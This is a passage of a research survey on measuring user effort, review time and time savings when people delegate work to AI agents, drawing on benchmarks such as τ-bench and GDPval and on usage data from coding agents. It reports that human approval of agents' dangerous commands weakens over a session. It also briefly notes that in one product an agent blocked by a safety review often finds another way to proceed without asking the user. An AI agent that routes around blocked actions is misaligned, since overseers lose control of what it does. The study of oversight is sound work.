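In both versions, participants found typing feedback less mentally demanding than editing the plan directly, but said that it matched their intentions less well. Typed feedback scored 5.62 for matching their intentions in the basic version, compared with 6.39 for direct editing. In the full version, the scores were 5.77 and 6.23. One participant compared asking the model to rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

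Mental effort can also fall because people stop checking the assistant's work. He et al. observed that participants often inspected intermediate results early in a session but accepted plausible answers later, when they were tired. A low effort rating is therefore a good result only if the answers are still correct.

### When the score and the user disagree

A model's score when tested alone may not predict how well people do with it. In 2022, Lee and colleagues used HALIE, a framework for evaluating people and language models together, and found that the model that performed best alone was not always the best when people used it. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer studies have found similar mismatches. In the basket-matching experiment described earlier, for example, two copies of GPT-5.2 were more accurate in the first round than people paired with the model.

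*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang et al., 2026) compared four search tools in a study of 80 students working in pairs. Two of the tools were AI agents, one of which answered questions from the model's own knowledge. The other, more elaborate agent followed the pair's conversation, searched the web, cited sources and asked clarifying questions. The remaining two tools were Google and a plug-in that listed search results in the chat.

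Students reported a lower workload with the AI agents but wrote less informative reports. The simpler agent improved teamwork most broadly, even though it couldn't search the web. The more elaborate one reduced the work of checking sources, but waiting for it and answering its questions could cancel out the time saved. Every pair had up to 20 minutes for research and 10 for writing, so the study is better suited to comparing workload and report quality than speed.

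Users' judgments of whether a conversation succeeded can differ from benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues had people play customers on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their efficiency ratings were almost the same for passed and failed conversations.

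The users may sometimes have been wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy, believing that the agent issued a refund when it didn't. But the automatic check can also reject an acceptable alternative solution, and later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks. An evaluator needs both the check and the user's judgement, and should examine the cases where they disagree.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

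Most of the evaluations described so far used simulated users, so their measures of user effort depend on how closely those users match real ones. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent and tasks the same and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

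The customers simulated by GPT-4o made the agent's job easier by writing fuller messages. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the simulated customers' messages. The simulated customers were also polite in 49% of their messages, compared with 15% for people. An agent needs more turns to get an order number from a customer who writes three words at a time than from one who gives all the details at the start.

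Real customers in *Screen Before You Serve* also wrote much shorter text, with a median length of 19 words compared with 111 for simulated customers. At the composing speed used earlier, 19 words take one minute to type and 111 take almost six. A quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight user turns, so some might have continued without it.

However, simulated users and people wrote messages of similar length in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), where users and AI models work together on visual tasks. The simulated users sent many more messages, while people mostly worked in silence. A correction for message length based on customer-service chats would therefore be wrong for this kind of task. The simulated users also exaggerated differences in skill. People's success rate rose from 50% on their first unassisted attempt to 79% on their last, but simulated novices scored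 25% and simulated experts 100%.

Training the simulator on real messages helps in some settings. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users were generally wordier and more easily satisfied than real ones. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closer to human behaviour but was still poor at deciding when to end a conversation, which matters a great deal for counting turns. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a version of UserLM scored 62 out of 100 for similarity to people, compared with 76 for the best simulator and 93 for one group of people measured against another. Zhou and colleagues think such specialised models struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions, which customer-service tasks require more than open-ended chat does.

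The choice of simulator also affects the results. With GPT-4o as the agent, *Lost in Simulation* reports success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. People then tried 18 of the tasks, grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five runs.

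The first gap is partly due to how the tasks were grouped. Some tasks fail five times in a row through bad luck, and would probably succeed a few times if rerun with the same simulator. Luck is less likely to explain the second gap. The agent averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, so rerunning the simulation would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it.

In the same study, the agent's success rate with human users also varied by dialect. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator that reproduced the average success rate would be wrong for both groups.

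These differences create a problem for measures that compare simulated and real users directly. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded programming sessions with a new agent and a simulated version of the original user, then calculates

burden-adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1).

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five messages, a new agent that meets every goal with five messages from the simulated user scores 1.0. An agent that meets only 60% of the goals but receives two messages scores 0.6 × (5 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or 1.2, so it ranks above the agent that met every goal.

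The score also changes if the simulated user is more or less talkative than the person it replaces, even when the agents are equally good. Rerunning the original agent with the same simulated user would give a fairer baseline, because the simulator's talkativeness would then affect both counts.

Better prompting may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings about people, some features became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then checking the ranking by having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The human trial still needs a fairly large number of tasks. METR's first trial covered 246, and its estimate of the change in time had a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide.

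## Time spent instructing an agent and reviewing its work

Counts of turns and tokens are most useful for measuring user effort when the user reads and answers each reply. They are less useful when an agent, an AI system that can run code, search and edit files, works for hours between messages. Suppose two programmers each send an agent one request and get back 2,000 lines of code. One accepts the code after a glance, while the other reviews it for two hours and finds a serious fault. Both transcripts contain one user turn and a similar number of tokens, so the counts don't reflect the two hours of review.

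In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers, and only 33% had three or more user messages. In the rest, the number of user messages can hardly distinguish an easy session from a demanding one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Three months earlier, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns was under 25 minutes.

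Agents can now complete much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). This figure is imprecise because the human completion times are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in those times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

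This result applies to tasks with checkable answers, and models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement. In most jobs, a person has to check whether the agent succeeded, which can take up much of the time the agent saved.

### When delegation saves time

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) include the time spent checking a model's work in their estimates. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, in 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the experts preferred its work.

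Patwardhan and colleagues then imagine a professional who gives the task to a model, reviews the result and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. Delegation saves time if this total is less than H. Subtracting (1 − w) × H from both sides gives the break-even condition:

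M + R < w × H.

Delegating a task to a model saves time only if the time the model takes plus the time a person spends reviewing its work is less than the model's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need alone. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The table applies this formula to the four models with published timings.

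| Model | Win rate | Model and review time (M + R) | Break-even limit (w × H) | Total, one attempt | Total, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 110 min | 51 min | 464 min | 882 min |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 111 min | 118 min | 398 min | 382 min |
| o3 | 35.2% | 112 min | 142 min | 373 min | 317 min |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 113 min | 158 min | 360 min | 291 min |

GPT-5 finished its attempt in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the professional. Including the time spent reviewing and redoing its work, the task takes 360 minutes instead of 404, only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the professional would spend an hour more per task than working alone.

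The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This takes (M + R) ÷ w on average, which is less than H under the same condition as before. Retrying therefore increases any existing saving, but also any loss. The calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success, but a model that fails a task once may well fail it again, which would make retrying take longer than calculated. Patwardhan and colleagues point out an error in the other direction, since a user can improve the prompt after each failure and gets faster at reviewing.

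These models are old, and less of the work from better ones would need redoing. But even a model that always succeeded would leave 109 minutes of review, so the work could be at most 3.7 times as fast unless review also became quicker.

More recent success rates come from OpenAI's own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without intervention, up from 23% in March. The break-even limit for a three-hour task therefore rose from 41 minutes to 83. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the limit for a six-hour task rose to 126 minutes.

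The kind of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. For each hour of human work replaced, a person could spend at most 47 minutes on review for the monitoring tasks and 15 minutes for the coding tasks. These limits are somewhat too strict, because an agent that needed one short correction counts as having failed.

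### How firm the 44 minutes are

GPT-5's saving of 44 minutes depends heavily on what counts as success. The formula counts any result that doesn't beat the human expert's as worthless, though few employers would. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a professional redid only that share of the lost tasks, this would be no more than about 18% of all tasks, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes.

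The average task length is uncertain too. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes in the formula, but elsewhere list a mean of 9.49 hours (about 569 minutes) for the same set of tasks. With the longer time, GPT-5 would save about 109 minutes per task.

The review time is also hard to apply to normal use. The 109 minutes come from graders who had at least two pieces of work to compare, so reviewing one might be quicker. But seeing an expert's version probably made the faults in the model's version easier to find.

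Averages can make delegation look better than it is. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) gives an example in which people still handle 20% of cases, but those cases take twice as long as average, so people keep 40% of the work. GDPval has the same problem because its published savings are based on the average failure rate multiplied by the average task time, even though win rates were lower on longer tasks. If the tasks GPT-5 failed would take a professional 18% longer than the average task, the 44-minute saving would disappear.

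The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a failure. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so this is unrealistic. If reviewers miss a share m of the failures, and each missed failure later costs L minutes, the expected time becomes

time = M + R + (1 − w) × [(1 − m) × H + m × L].

If L is left out, careless review looks efficient. A professional who accepted all of GPT-5's work would spend 113 minutes per task and appear to work 3.6 times as fast. If reviewers miss one failure in five, GPT-5 no longer saves time once the average missed failure loses more than about 12.8 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out losses from catastrophic mistakes.

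Reviewers seem to miss faults in practice. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 code changes that agents had written and project maintainers had accepted. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes accepted by the same projects over the same period. Agents wrote 76.4% of the fixes entirely by themselves, which reduces the human work, but someone may still have had to notice the fault and check the fix.

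### The missing time for instructions

GDPval is a one-shot test in which the model gets the full context in a single prompt and cannot ask questions. The formula leaves out the time a user would spend writing that prompt and answering the model. A user of GPT-5 could spend up to 44 minutes on instructions before delegation stopped saving time. At the composing speed of 19 words a minute used earlier, the user could write about 840 words in that time, but the 44 minutes would also have to include finding the reference files that two thirds of the tasks required.

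Writing shorter prompts may not save time overall. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble inferring the missing context. For a 404-minute task, each percentage point of success is worth about four minutes, so skipping 20 minutes of instructions would save time overall only if it lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points.

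### Work displaced per hour of attention

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a ratio that includes the time for instructions:

leverage = human work displaced ÷ (planning time + interruption time + review time).

Suppose a report would take an analyst eight hours. She spends 30 minutes writing instructions, answers three questions from the agent at ten minutes each, and reviews the result for an hour. Her leverage is the eight hours of work displaced divided by the two hours she spent, or 4. The ratio excludes the agent's working time, which makes sense if she can do other work meanwhile. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. For such users, Loosmore suggests adding up the work displaced by all the agents over a period and dividing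 it by the hours the user spent.

Loosmore argues that every task requires a certain amount of information from the user, who can only choose when to supply it. A vague request leads to more questions during the work or more corrections afterwards. This resembles the trade-off that Clark and Brennan described for conversation. Loosmore says the later phases take more effort, but also lists the relative effort of each phase as an open question, so the argument doesn't establish that users should write longer instructions.

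Loosmore also claims that the direction of information flow determines which tools help. Dictating instead of typing should mainly shorten planning, because most information goes from the user to the agent during planning. A well-designed diagram of the results should mainly shorten review. Loosmore expects the time spent on interruptions and review to shrink towards zero as the agent remembers more of its earlier work and automatic checks take over, leaving only the time needed to explain what is new about a task. The prediction about review is more doubtful, since someone still has to establish that the automatic checks are reliable.

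*Leverage Laws* contains no measurements. It outlines an experiment in which people would do matched tasks with faster input or a clearer display, to see whether each change shortens the phase it is expected to shorten. The displaced work would be difficult to measure because someone has to estimate how long the task would have taken without the agent, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged this. Loosmore suggests timing matched tasks or asking a panel to estimate the work, but warns that a panel tends to overestimate it when the result looks plausible but contains subtle errors.

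The ratio assumes that the agent succeeds, and multiplying the displaced work by the success rate corrects for this. With GDPval's figures for GPT-5 and no time counted for instructions, the corrected ratio is 0.39 × 404 ÷ 109, or 1.45. The user saves time when the value is above 1. This is the same as the break-even condition, except that it leaves out the model's running time.

Leverage has two weaknesses as a score for comparing agents. A ten-minute job that needs one minute of attention has a leverage of 10 but saves only nine minutes, while the analyst's report has a leverage of 4 and saves six hours. Also, if she cuts her review from an hour to 30 minutes, her leverage rises to 5.3 even if she misses a serious error as a result.

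### How often people step in

SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 real sessions between programmers and agents in public software projects. Of the Claude Code user prompts analysed, 45.7% corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Including interruptions raises the share only to 50.2%, so an evaluation that counted only interruptions would miss most corrections. Agents asked for clarification in 3.4% of turns.

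People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone.

Experience also changes how people supervise. Newer Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users therefore appear to intervene more than beginners if an evaluator counts interruptions, but less if the evaluator counts approvals.

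Users can give very different amounts of attention to the approvals an agent requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an individual action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may be more open to disagreement than routine commands. But users also see far more requests for individual actions, sometimes hundreds a day, and may stop reading them.

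### Better work or less checking

Fewer interventions can mean that the agent needs less help. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence of improvement, although the intervention average covers all sessions and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

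The number of interventions also falls when people stop checking. For its study of approvals, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers became worse at supervising the agent as the session went on, but judged by interventions alone, the agent would seem to need less supervision. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers.

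An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making the check the default in its product, but the gap is very large. Removing approval requests can therefore spare users work without making them less safe, at least for the kinds of command the check recognises.

Product settings can lower the number of interventions even if neither the agent nor the user changes. The programming editor Cursor has a mode in which software reviews risky actions. When the software blocks one, the agent can often find another way to proceed without asking the user. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. This percentage depends on how the company has set up the review, so comparing it with the rate for a product that asks about every command would be misleading.

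The amount of code that people write themselves is also an unclear sign of quality. In SWE-chat, agents wrote at least 99% of the final code in 18.3% of sessions in February 2026 and in 52.6% by early September. Code from such sessions introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand added lines as code written by people alone. This could be because people review agents' code less carefully, or because they give agents different kinds of projects.

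Reviewers may make fewer corrections because the agent's work is better or because they check it less carefully. To distinguish the two, an evaluator could plant known faults in the agent's output, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and record how many the reviewers find and how long they take. If reviewers rarely correct the agent's own work, that work is probably good if they find nine out of ten planted faults, but their few corrections are no evidence of quality if they find only one in ten. The planted faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a wrong assumption in a financial forecast can be much harder to spot than a command that deletes a database.
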